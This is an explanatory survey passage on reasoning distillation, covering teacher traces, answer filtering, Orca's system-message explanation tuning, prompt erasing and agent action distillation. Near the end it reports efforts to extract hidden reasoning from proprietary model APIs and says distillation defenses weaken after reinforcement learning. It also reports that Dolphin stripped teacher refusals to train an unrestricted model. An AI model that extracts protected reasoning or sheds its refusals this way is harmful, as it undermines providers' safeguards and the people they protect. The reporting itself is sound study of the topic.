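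The student was T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. It solved 8.11% of GSM8K problems after training on answers alone and 21.99% after training on PaLM's traces. Training on GSM8K's human-written solutions gave 19.94%. When a calculator corrected the arithmetic in the student's reasoning, the score rose to 38.21%, so arithmetic was again a large part of the problem. A student trained on only 1,067 of PaLM's traces scored 11.22%, so the number of traces also mattered. The experiment doesn't show whether the hint helped, because Magister and colleagues did not report training a student on traces written without it.

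Magister and colleagues report conflicting results for StrategyQA. They write in one passage that training on PaLM's traces raised the student's score from 68.12% to 71.98%. In their table of results, however, 71.98% is the score after training on the reasoning supplied with the dataset, and PaLM's traces give 67.15%, slightly below the score after training on answers alone. The table is more likely to be right, because they later write that the dataset's own reasoning worked best.

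A teacher that is given the answer may mention it in its reasoning. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher descriptions of patients together with the correct diagnoses. They told it to save the diagnosis for the end of its reasoning, but it still wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". The 1.5-billion-parameter student learned the phrase and used it in 33.9% of its outputs, although its test inputs did not include the diagnosis. In 89.1% of those outputs, it named the wrong disease, and it usually gave that disease as its final diagnosis.

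When Singh and colleagues deleted these phrases from the traces and retrained the student, its accuracy rose from 17.2% to 19.6%. The teacher scored 15.5% without the diagnoses. The harm was concentrated in outputs that named a wrong disease, where the original student was right only 2.7% of the time, compared with 20.5% in outputs without the phrase. These cases were also harder to begin with, since the retrained student scored only about 8 points higher on them than the original student did.

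Another way to keep difficult questions is to help the teacher only when it fails. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes traces repaired with hints. The teacher solved only 768 of the problems unaided. Training on those traces alone produced part of the average gain that the repaired set did, but none of the gain at the highest scores or on AIME. Removing 121 repaired traces with faults such as leaked blocks of reasoning mainly improved the highest scores, and removing 219 with excessive hints mainly helped the student stop instead of repeating itself.

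### Changing what the student learns from a trace

A student can learn a trace in parts instead of as one block of text. Shridhar and colleagues had GPT-3 divide problems into smaller questions. For the robe problem, the first question is how many bolts of white fibre the robe takes, and the second is how many bolts it takes in total. They trained two students, one to write the smaller questions and the other to answer them in turn.

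Their largest student on GSM8K, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, scored 4.62% after training on answers alone and 14.10% after training on solutions written by people. Training on GPT-3's traces gave 12.85%, slightly worse than the human solutions. Adding GPT-3's smaller questions to the human solutions and using two students raised the score to 17.89%. A score of 21.08% required GPT-3 to supply the smaller questions during the test as well.

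On SVAMP, which has no written-out solutions, GPT-3's traces raised the student's score from 7.40% to 23.60%, and dividing the problems lowered it to 18.14%. On StrategyQA, GPT-3's reasoning lowered the scores of two of the three students that Shridhar and colleagues tested. This matches the StrategyQA results from Ho and colleagues and from Magister and colleagues. The questions depend on facts that a small model may not know, and a few thousand traces about other facts are unlikely to supply them.

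Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, kept the answer and the reasoning apart. Their word for the teacher's reasoning was "rationale", and they made writing it a second task beside the main task of giving the answer, or label. The student sees each question twice in training, once with a prefix that calls for the label and once with a prefix that calls for the rationale. The total loss is

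$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), \hat r_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the student, $\ell$ is the ordinary token-by-token loss, $\hat r_i$ is the teacher's rationale for question $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second task. In one question, Jesse's room measures 11 by 15 feet, and she already has 16 square feet of carpet. The label is (11 × 15) − 16. The rationale adds that area is length times width, a rule that the student would otherwise have to work out from many examples.

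In use, the student gets only the label prefix and answers without writing any reasoning, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. Hsieh and colleagues compared this method with training on answers alone and with the usual method of joining the reasoning and the answer. The teacher was PaLM, and the student was a 220-million-parameter T5 model. The table shows the percentages of correct answers:

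| Training method | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Reasoning and answer joined | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Training the student to produce the reasoning and the answer as one output hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Training it to produce them separately helped on all four tests, though the gain was substantial only on ANLI, a difficult set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. This method also needed less data. On e-SNLI, it did better with 12.5% of the training examples than answer-only training did with all of them. The high SVAMP scores are not comparable with those of Ho and colleagues' students, probably because a student that can leave its answer as an expression doesn't have to do the arithmetic. On harder problems,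 though, the student can't work out intermediate results before answering.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Wei and colleagues had warned that faulty reasoning can lead to right answers, especially on multiple-choice questions. To see how often an answer filter lets such traces through, Ho and colleagues read the traces that had passed it for 170 of the 258 Date Understanding training questions. They rejected 47 (28%) for containing wrong steps or irrelevant ones that could mislead. Random guessing alone can't explain so many faulty traces, because the questions have five or six options, and a teacher that guessed whenever its reasoning failed would have produced only about a tenth of its right answers by luck.

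Reasoning can also go slightly wrong and still lead to the right option. In one question, Jane was born on the last day of February 2000 and turns 16 today, and the student had to give the date a month ago. The student took today to be 28 February 2016, although 2016 was a leap year, and counted back to 28 January. That wasn't an option, and the student picked 29 January, the correct answer.

Wrong reasoning can also reach the right answer on questions that aren't multiple choice. In one GSM8K question, Zaid earns $6,000 a month, and the task is to find what he has left after rent, fuel, a donation and gifts to his family. The correct answer is $350. The student put the rent at $300 instead of $1,500 and the fuel at $150 instead of $2,000, then did sums that made no sense, and still got $350. If a teacher had written these two traces, a filter that checks only the final answer would have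 kept both.

Ho and colleagues then trained students on three versions of the Date Understanding traces and tested them on 111 questions. The 6.7-billion-parameter student got 67 right after training on all 170 traces, 61 after training on the 123 that had passed the reading by hand, and 56 after training on 123 chosen at random from the 170. The student therefore did better with sound traces than with the same number of random ones, and better still when the 47 flawed traces were added to the sound ones. The differences are only five or six questions on one test, although the three versions ranked in the same order for the 1.3-billion-parameter student.

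A trace can also contain sound reasoning followed by unrelated text. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) gives examples from programming, where the checking program extracts and runs only the code, but the student trains on the whole response, including any unrelated text after the code. In a maths example, one response correctly worked out that Heidi can paint a fifth of a wall in nine minutes, then began discussing spelling. Selecting the correct response to which the teacher assigned the highest probability gave a short, clean solution to this problem, but in other cases it favoured repetitive text.

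### Testing each choice separately

Developers who collected traces from reasoning models often copied their dataset design from earlier projects. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested those design choices in more than 1,000 experiments. For each option, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, programming and science. They kept the best option at each step before testing the next. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to generate the traces until the step where they compared teachers.

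The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Among 27 sources of programming questions, average scores ranged from 21.6% to 38.8%. Questions written by people had no clear advantage over questions written by a model, and in maths the best source of each kind scored about the same. Variety didn't help much, since mixing the two best programming sources gave 41.3% and mixing the best 16 gave 36.4%. Choosing harder questions helped. For programming, Guha and colleagues had a small OpenAI model rate the questions' difficulty and kept the hardest. For maths and science, they kept the questions that drew the longest responses from another model. The best filters improved on a random selection by 4% in maths and 6% in programming.

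The next experiments help to explain why Ho and colleagues gained so much from 64 traces per question. Guha and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, so more traces per question meant fewer questions. In science, about 2,000 questions with 16 traces each gave an average of 36.2%, and 31,600 questions with one trace each gave 35.0%. A developer who runs out of good questions can therefore enlarge a dataset by adding traces to the ones already there. Developers can get different answers from a teacher by random sampling or, as Orca's developers did, by varying the system messages.

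The answer filter, on which the earlier studies had relied, brought no significant gain. Ho, Magister and Shridhar and their colleagues had all applied it without reporting a comparison with unfiltered traces. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 traces, filtered them in different ways and trained on 31,600 of the traces that remained. These were the average scores for maths data:

| Traces used | Average score (%) |
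|---|---|
| All 63,200, unfiltered | 41.9 |
| Half, chosen at random | 41.6 |
| The shortest | 41.1 |
| Those without non-English text | 41.1 |
| Those that a GPT model had judged correct | 40.0 |
| Those without long paragraphs | 38.0 |

Filtering the data by checking answers did slightly worse than selecting it at random. For programming and science, some filters did better than random selection, but training on all the data did about as well as any of them, so the team dropped the filtering step.

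Filtering out traces with wrong answers can also remove useful training data. Some maths questions call for a proof, which a program that compares final answers can't check reliably. When Guha and colleagues removed such questions from an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples, the student's average score fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. Wrong traces may also contain many useful steps before the mistake, especially when they are thousands of tokens long.

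The effect of checking traces also depends on the student. On that earlier dataset, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 45.0% after training on unchecked traces and 41.9% after training on checked ones. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% with unchecked traces and 64.5% with checked ones. A developer training a larger student therefore has more reason to check answers.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was the best teacher, although the larger DeepSeek-R1 beat it by 9 points on a programming test, 8 on GPQA's hardest questions and 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance exams. Students trained on QwQ's traces averaged 44.2% against 42.3% for DeepSeek-R1's with programming data, and 44.2% against 41.6% with maths data. Those trained on traces from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, averaged only about 30% on both. Claude 3.7, from Anthropic, was also a worse teacher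 than DeepSeek-R1 when the team had it answer the questions in three existing sets. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, more capable teachers did produce better students, perhaps because all four teachers were versions of GPT-3.

For the final dataset, Guha and colleagues combined the best-performing choices and collected 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. They removed training questions that closely resembled test questions, including any that shared a run of 13 tokens with one. The student they trained on these traces, OpenThinker3-7B, outscored other models of about its size whose training data was public. On many of the tests, its scores were still rising as the number of traces approached a million.

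## How Orca used system messages to collect explanations

Most of the early student models learned one kind of task at a time, usually from questions with a single correct answer. By 2023, several groups wanted a small model that would respond to any request, as ChatGPT does. They took LLaMA, a family of models whose weights Meta had shared with researchers, and fine-tuned it on answers from stronger proprietary models. Researchers call the results imitation models. *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the sizes of their datasets. Alpaca, from Stanford University, learned from 52,000 instructions with answers by a GPT-3.5 model. Vicuna learned from about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and cost about $300 to train. WizardLM learned from 250,000 examples, which a model created by rewriting simple instructions to make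 them harder.

All three learned from requests paired with answers. According to *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023), the weakness of this format is that terse answers leave out the reasoning, so the student can learn to write in the teacher's style while getting the substance wrong. ChatGPT often explains its answers unprompted, so the shared conversations must have contained some reasoning, but nobody had asked for it systematically.

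To train Orca, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft put system messages in front of the questions to tell the teacher model how to explain its answers. Each training example contained the system message, the question and the answer. They called the method explanation tuning.

### How explanation tuning works

The developers first write a set of system messages by hand. The messages don't mention any particular task, so the same one can stand in front of a logic puzzle or a request for a summary. Xu and colleagues quote two of Orca's: "You must generate a detailed and long answer." and "explain like I'm five, think step-by-step". The developers then combine the messages with questions from a large collection, send each combination to the teacher and save the answer. The dataset is

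$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s, x, y) \;:\; s \in \mathcal{S},\; x \in \mathcal{X},\; y \sim p_T(\,\cdot \mid s, x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of system messages, $\mathcal{X}$ is the collection of questions, and $y$ is the answer that the teacher $p_T$ writes when it receives $s$ and $x$ together. The student then learns to produce $y$ from the other two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \;\sum_{i} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid s, x, y_{<i})$$

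As is usual in fine-tuning, the inner sum covers only the answer's tokens, but the system message is part of the input for each of them.

Unlike earlier work, Orca kept the system message in the training text. Ho and colleagues had left their instruction, "Let's think step by step", out of the training examples, which worked because every training answer had the same form. Orca used many messages, so the same question could have a long formal answer in one example and a childlike one in another. Keeping the messages lets the student associate each one with a way of answering, which it would otherwise have no way to predict.

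Mitra and colleagues also point out that strong models change their answers when the system message changes, so a teacher given $M$ kinds of questions and $N$ messages can write $M \times N$ kinds of answers. With 100 kinds of questions and ten messages, that makes 1,000. Varying the message lets a developer choose how the answers differ, whereas Ho and colleagues got several traces for one question by random sampling, which leaves the differences to chance.

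A student trained in this way could in principle learn to follow messages that were not in its training data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, using far more messages than earlier projects had. Open models adapted poorly to new system messages, and the researchers suspected the cause was training with a single generic one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They had GPT-4 Turbo write 197,000 system messages, three for each of about 66,000 requests, and an answer to suit each message. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on this data and gave it 921 test prompts with new messages. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo's or better in 72.4% of comparisons. The messages described what a user values in an answer, such as plain language or several alternative solutions, so the experiment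 supports Orca's three-part format but does not test its explanations.

### Where the questions came from

Orca's developers took their questions from FLAN-v2, a Google collection that Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Flan Collection*. It combines three earlier collections with extra datasets for reasoning, dialogue and writing programs, and contains about 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks. The tasks include answering questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, people wrote templates, sentences with gaps that turn a dataset entry into a request in plain English.

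The collection also adds tasks by reversing some of its existing ones. A question-answering dataset, for example, yields a second task in which the model receives the answer and has to write the question. Longpre and colleagues tested this on a T5 model with 3 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 50.3% on MMLU after training on the full collection and 41.7% after training without the reversed tasks. Scores on tasks outside the training data also kept rising as the number of training tasks grew, in all but the smallest model they tried. This made FLAN-v2 an obvious source for a student model meant to handle many kinds of request.

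Mitra and colleagues report that Orca used four of the five parts of the FLAN-v2 collection, leaving out the dialogues. They count 1,913 tasks in those four parts, which is more than Longpre and colleagues count in all five. The counts differ because there is no fixed rule for what makes one task. FLAN-v2 has an answer to each question, but only a small part of it includes reasoning, so ChatGPT wrote 5 million new answers for Orca and GPT-4 wrote 1 million.

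However, Xu and colleagues note that questions built from templates lack variety and may differ from what people would naturally ask. Vicuna's shared conversations were fewer, but they contained real requests.

Two open projects tried to rebuild the dataset, and their records give a clearer idea of its contents. OpenOrca's description on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lists four fields for each record: an identifier that includes the part of FLAN-v2 the question came from, the system message, the question and the teacher's response. The records leave out FLAN-v2's own answer, so anyone who wants to check the teacher's final answers has to look up the originals.

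OpenOrca's developers collected about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and 3.2 million from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They fell short of Microsoft's total, partly because their copies of FLAN-v2 were incomplete. The Orca paper reports 150,000 questions from the chain-of-thought part of FLAN-v2, but they found only about 75,000 and suspected that Microsoft had either left something out of its description or misreported the figure.

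Hartford, in *Dolphin*, describes a similar project, which he began because he expected Microsoft to keep its data private. He followed Orca's mix of questions and its distribution of system messages. He too found about 75,000 chain-of-thought questions, but the two counts may not be independent because several people contributed to both projects. After removing many duplicates from the questions for GPT-3.5, he had 3.5 million records. If Microsoft's set contained the same duplicates, its 5 million ChatGPT answers cover fewer than 5 million distinct questions.

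Hartford then deleted the records in which the teacher refused or avoided a question, because he wanted a model without the teacher's restrictions. A student model learns these refusals along with everything else in the answers unless the developer removes them.

### One question under three system messages

The following example illustrates the format and does not come from Orca's data. The question is whether a shop is open at a certain time, and an ordinary dataset would store it with the answer "No". Here the teacher answers it three times, each with a different system message. Xu and colleagues quote the first two messages, and the third is made up. Each row is one training record.

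| System message | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| You must generate a detailed and long answer. | A shop closes at 5 p.m., but an hour earlier on Fridays. Is it open at 4:30 p.m. on a Friday? | The shop normally closes at 5 p.m. On Fridays it closes an hour earlier, which is 4 p.m. The time in the question, 4:30 p.m., is half an hour after that. On other days the shop would still be open, but on a Friday it has already closed. The answer is no. |
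| explain like I'm five, think step-by-step | A shop closes at 5 p.m., but an hour earlier on Fridays. Is it open at 4:30 p.m. on a Friday? | First, the shop usually shuts its door when the clock says 5. Next, Friday is special, and the door shuts one hour sooner, at 4. Last, half past four comes after four. So no, the door is already shut! |
| Give your answer first, then justify it. | A shop closes at 5 p.m., but an hour earlier on Fridays. Is it open at 4:30 p.m. on a Friday? | No. The shop closes at 4 p.m. on Fridays, and 4:30 p.m. is later than that. |

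The answer "No" alone would teach the student very little, because it could guess correctly half the time. The first two records also show the subtraction, the comparison of the two times, and which rule applies on a Friday. The third contains the same facts in a less useful order, because the student has to produce "No" before it has worked anything out. Wei and colleagues had found no gain from placing the reasoning after the answer in the prompts they tested.

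### ChatGPT's answers first, then GPT-4's

The student did not see all of this data at once. Orca's developers used what they called progressive learning, in which the student trains on ChatGPT's answers first and on GPT-4's afterwards. Mitra and colleagues give the full schedule for Orca 2, which followed the same principle with newer LLaMA 2 models as students:

1. One pass through the questions and original answers in FLAN-v2.
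2. Three passes through the 5 million ChatGPT answers from the first Orca.
3. Four passes through the 1 million GPT-4 answers from the first Orca, together with about 817,000 new examples.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the three stages took about 17, 40 and 23 hours on 32 graphics processors.

One reason for the order is that a small student may struggle to learn from a very strong teacher. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found that a student network does worse when the gap between it and its teacher is large, and that a network of intermediate size, called a teacher assistant, can bridge the gap. ChatGPT has a similar place in Orca's training. In the 2019 method, however, the assistant learns from the large teacher and then teaches the student, whereas Orca learned from ChatGPT and then directly from GPT-4, and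 ChatGPT learned nothing from GPT-4 for this purpose.

Cost is the other likely reason for training on ChatGPT's answers before GPT-4's. In 2023 OpenAI charged much less for ChatGPT's answers, so a developer could afford millions of them to cover a wide range of tasks and save GPT-4's for the end of training, when they would have the last influence on the student's weights.

A more recent experiment gives some support to the first reason. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of GSM8K's training questions, with one of three larger Qwen models as the teacher. They then tested each student on the full GSM8K test set.

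| Teacher (billions of parameters) | Teacher's accuracy on easy questions (%) | Student trained on easy questions (%) | Teacher's accuracy on hard questions (%) | Student trained on hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85.5 | 41.8 | 61.1 | 39.4 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 44.0 | 82.3 | 42.0 |
| 7 | 96.7 | 43.2 | 90.6 | 42.4 |

The middle teacher was best for easy questions and the strongest was best for hard ones. Cao and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between how often the teacher is right and how easily the student can imitate it. But the difference between the two larger teachers is less than one percentage point in both cases, or about ten test questions at most, while the smallest teacher was clearly worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using a weak teacher than against using the strongest one.

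Cao and colleagues then raised the difficulty of the questions and the strength of the teacher together, so that the weakest teacher answered the easiest questions and the strongest answered the hardest. This worked better than changing only the questions or only the teacher. Orca changed the teacher but drew the questions for both teachers from FLAN-v2 without sorting them by difficulty, so its schedule is closer to the version that changed only the teacher.

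### Orca 2 and the missing instruction

General messages such as "think step-by-step" don't get the best answer from a teacher model on every task. Mitra and colleagues show this by asking GPT-4 to put the five shuffled sentences of a story in order. In the story, Bruce, a police officer who often sees bad traffic accidents, goes to one and recognises his friend Tanya's car. He is scared until he finds out that she is all right. The correct order is 4-2-3-5-1.

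Without special instructions, GPT-4 answered 4-3-1-5-2, which has Bruce scared for his friend before he recognises her car. With a system message telling it to reason step by step, it wrote out five steps and answered 4-3-5-2-1, which is closer but interrupts the rescue scene with the remark about bad accidents. With a third message telling it to explain its answer, it gave 4-3-1-5-2 again, but then put the sentences in the right order, 4-2-3-5-1, in its explanation.

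Only the fourth message worked. It gave steps for this kind of task: find the theme of the story, look for causes and effects, find the sentence that could come first, put the rest in order and write down the numbers.

Mitra and colleagues concluded that the right strategy depends on the task. They also argued that the best strategy for a small model may differ from the best one for its teacher. GPT-4 can often answer a hard question directly, but a student that copies the direct answer may lack the capacity to work it out in one go and would do better to break the problem into steps. Orca 2 was therefore supposed to learn several strategies and when to use each of them. Mitra and colleagues call this cautious reasoning. The strategies include:

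- answering directly
- reasoning step by step
- recalling relevant facts before writing the answer
- recalling facts, reasoning about them and then answering
- extracting the relevant parts of a text before answering

To build Orca 2's data, Microsoft's researchers chose 1,448 FLAN-v2 tasks, leaving out many that had been made by reversing others. They sorted the tasks by hand into 23 categories and 126 sub-categories, so that one detailed system message could serve every task in a sub-category. The first Orca's performance helped them decide which strategy each kind of task needed. According to Microsoft's announcement post, *Orca 2*, they could also call the teacher model several times for a single answer. This produced about 602,000 examples. They added about 160,000 maths problems, along with 55,000 examples that had worked examples in the prompt, which they made by regrouping data from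 the first Orca.

Before training, Mitra and colleagues replaced the detailed system message in each of the 602,000 examples with the same general one, a technique they call prompt erasing. The general message describes Orca as an AI model from Microsoft and includes the sentences "You are a cautious assistant. You carefully follow instructions," but it doesn't explain how to solve a task. For the story about Bruce, the student's training record would consist of this message, the five shuffled sentences and the teacher's fourth answer, with its theme, causes and effects, and final order. The student never sees the procedure that led the teacher to answer that way.

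Removing the procedure changes what the student has to learn to reduce its loss. If the record contained the procedure, the student could predict the form of the answer by following it. Without it, the student has to infer the right strategy from the question alone, learning for example that shuffled stories need one approach and simple factual questions another. This also suits how people use models, since they rarely write a system message that sets out a method for their question.

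Orca 2 left the teacher's instructions out of the student's training prompts, much as Ho and colleagues had left out "Let's think step by step". Orca 2's student could also learn to choose between ways of answering, because its training answers followed many different instructions, whereas Ho and colleagues had given their teacher only one.

### How far the student chooses for itself

If Orca 2 had learned to pick a strategy entirely from the question, a system message that does not mention strategies should make little difference. Mitra and colleagues tested their models both with an empty system message and with the general one from training. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

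| Test | Empty system message (%) | General system message (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| GSM8K | 59.1 | 65.7 |
| MMLU | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| AGIEval | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| RACE | 82.9 | 79.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| ARC Easy | 92.9 | 85.3 |

The message helped most on GSM8K and on DROP, which asks questions about a passage that require adding, counting or sorting. It hurt on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams for Chinese students, and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern for chain-of-thought prompting, with gains concentrated in calculation. The student probably learned to associate the general message with careful, worked-out answers because that message accompanied most of them in training. Its choice of strategy therefore still depends partly on the system message. It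 reasons at length when the message is present, even on questions where reasoning doesn't help, and reasons less when the message is absent.

In three tests that involved summarising or answering from a supplied text, the message also led Orca 2 to add more statements that the text did not support. Mitra and colleagues read some of these outputs and found that the model had extrapolated from the text while reasoning and then put the results, which were often true, in its summary.

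Removing an instruction can also leave traces of it in the answer. The answers from Singh and colleagues' teacher sometimes mentioned the diagnosis it had secretly received, and their student copied the phrase even though it had been given no diagnosis. A teacher that follows a detailed procedure could similarly refer to "the steps above", and a student would learn to refer to steps that are not in its prompt. GPT-4's answer about Bruce avoids this problem because it follows the procedure without mentioning it.

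Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P^2O*, addressed a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its successful attempts at problems. On the hardest problems every attempt fails, so the model has nothing to learn from. Lu and colleagues searched for helper prompts that got the model to solve some of these problems, then trained it on the successful attempts paired with the problems alone. They left out the prompts for much the same reason as Orca 2's developers, so that the model would not need them in use.

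Some tokens in these attempts are likely only with the helper prompt. Lu and colleagues compared each token's probability with and without the prompt, and left the token out of training if removing the prompt cut its probability more than a hundredfold or raised it more than tenfold. Without this filter, the model kept pace for most of the run, then its performance collapsed. With it, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 63.0% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 54.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, though the search for better prompts also contributed to that gain. Orca 2's developers trained on every token of the teacher's answers, including any that made sense only with the deleted message.

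Developers can also apply the idea to a single system message that they would otherwise send with every request. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes training Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to behave as if they had received a system message optimised for medical or safety questions. The researchers measured the models' accuracy on a separate set of 500 test examples.

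## When the teacher's reasoning is hidden or its use is restricted

Orca's developers could collect GPT-4's explanations because GPT-4 wrote them in its answers. The strongest proprietary models now reason in a separate chain of thought that the companies running them hide from users. Users receive the answer and often a short summary of the reasoning.

A developer therefore chooses mainly between open-weight and proprietary teachers. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, shows its full reasoning, and its licence may allow others to train on it. Guha and colleagues used the open-weight teachers DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. A proprietary model may be more capable, but it shows less of its reasoning, and its terms may forbid using its answers to train a competitor.

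Developers sometimes choose to shorten a teacher's traces, but when a provider returns only summaries, the provider decides what to leave out. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries are a small fraction of the length of the reasoning, and a cheaper, less capable model typically writes them. One summary omitted all the mathematics and covered only the end of the reasoning, where the model considered how to format its answer. Full traces have faults too. In 9 of 18 traces from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on AIME problems, the model stated the answer before deriving it. A student trained on those traces could learn to do the same and lose the benefit of reasoning first.

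Outsiders have extracted hidden reasoning from commercial models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes one such effort that the company stopped.

OpenAI also tightened its usage policies from 20 November 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Customers may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's. The policies also forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, and they apply to people who do this work for someone else and train no model themselves. A company that used Orca's method today to build a rival to ChatGPT would appear to violate these policies.

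### What exact traces add

On the same day, OpenAI published an experiment on whether hiding the reasoning makes a difference, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 日本時事新聞, a teacher of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked through programming and defensive security tasks. Two copies of one student model then trained on the results, one with the summaries that users see and the other with the full reasoning. Both had a light round of reinforcement learning afterwards. These were their scores on two security tests, before and after that last stage, with the largest allowance of tokens for reasoning (about 520,000):

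| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries (%) | Trained on full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Full traces gave better scores on both tests. But with an allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning (18.0% against 13.6%). Full traces therefore helped when the student could reason at length. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning private, and says it will repeat the test with other students and training procedures.

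Reinforcement learning can make up for much of the missing reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama student trained on a teacher's full maths traces with one trained on approximate traces rebuilt from summaries and answers. The second student did worse immediately after distillation, but after reinforcement learning the two scored about the same on the harder maths tests. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Javaheri and colleagues explain that the traces only need to get the student to solve harder problems some of the time, because reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably.

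OpenAI's gap, by contrast, narrowed only from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro and widened from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench. The studies differ in subject, in the amount of reinforcement learning and in how they used the summaries, so both results could be right. Javaheri and colleagues tested only students of up to 3 billion parameters, and only on maths, which is very different from the long security tasks that concern OpenAI.

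### Learning from the teacher's actions

For some tasks, a student can do without the teacher's reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They used two benchmarks: AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps for a user, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes faults in real software projects.

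The students were Qwen models that already wrote their reasoning in a marked block of text before each action. Kopiczko and colleagues recorded a teacher's attempts at the training tasks and made three versions of the data. The first kept the teacher's reasoning in the block. The second left the block empty and kept only the actions. The third also left the block empty but added a summary of one or two sentences between it and the action. In the tests, every student could write its own reasoning in the block.

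Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, so they added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j\mid h_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid h_k)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h_k)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the $n$ tokens taken from the teacher, where $y_j$ is the next token, $h_j$ is the text before it and $p$ is the student's probability. The second term covers $m$ tokens from responses that the student wrote to unrelated prompts before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from its original ones, $p_{\text{old}}$. Training on full traces lowered the smaller student's AIME score from 74.7% to 68.9% without the second term, and to 74.2% with it.

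The first set of experiments used an open-weight teacher, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 60.7% of the AppWorld tasks and 69.3% of the SWE-bench ones. The table shows the percentages that the students solved:

| Training text | Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench | Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 7.3 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
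| Actions only | 17.9 | 5.5 | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| Actions and full reasoning | 29.2 | 3.9 | 27.8 | 21.1 |
| Actions and summaries | 34.5 | 15.1 | 29.8 | 21.7 |

Training on actions alone doubled one of the four scores and more than doubled the other three. Adding the full reasoning clearly helped in two cases and made little difference in the other two. Summaries of the reasoning did at least as well as the full reasoning in all four cases, though their lead was statistically significant only for the smaller student on SWE-bench. On AppWorld, the summaries averaged 26 tokens, compared with 124 for the full reasoning.

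One reason may be that students trained on the full reasoning more often ran out of tokens before finishing. This happened in 20% of the smaller model's AppWorld attempts and 35% of the larger model's, compared with at most 10% for the other trained students. The smaller model also adopted the teacher's wording, opening 85% of its early reasoning blocks on AppWorld with "The user wants". The students trained on actions or summaries kept their own style.

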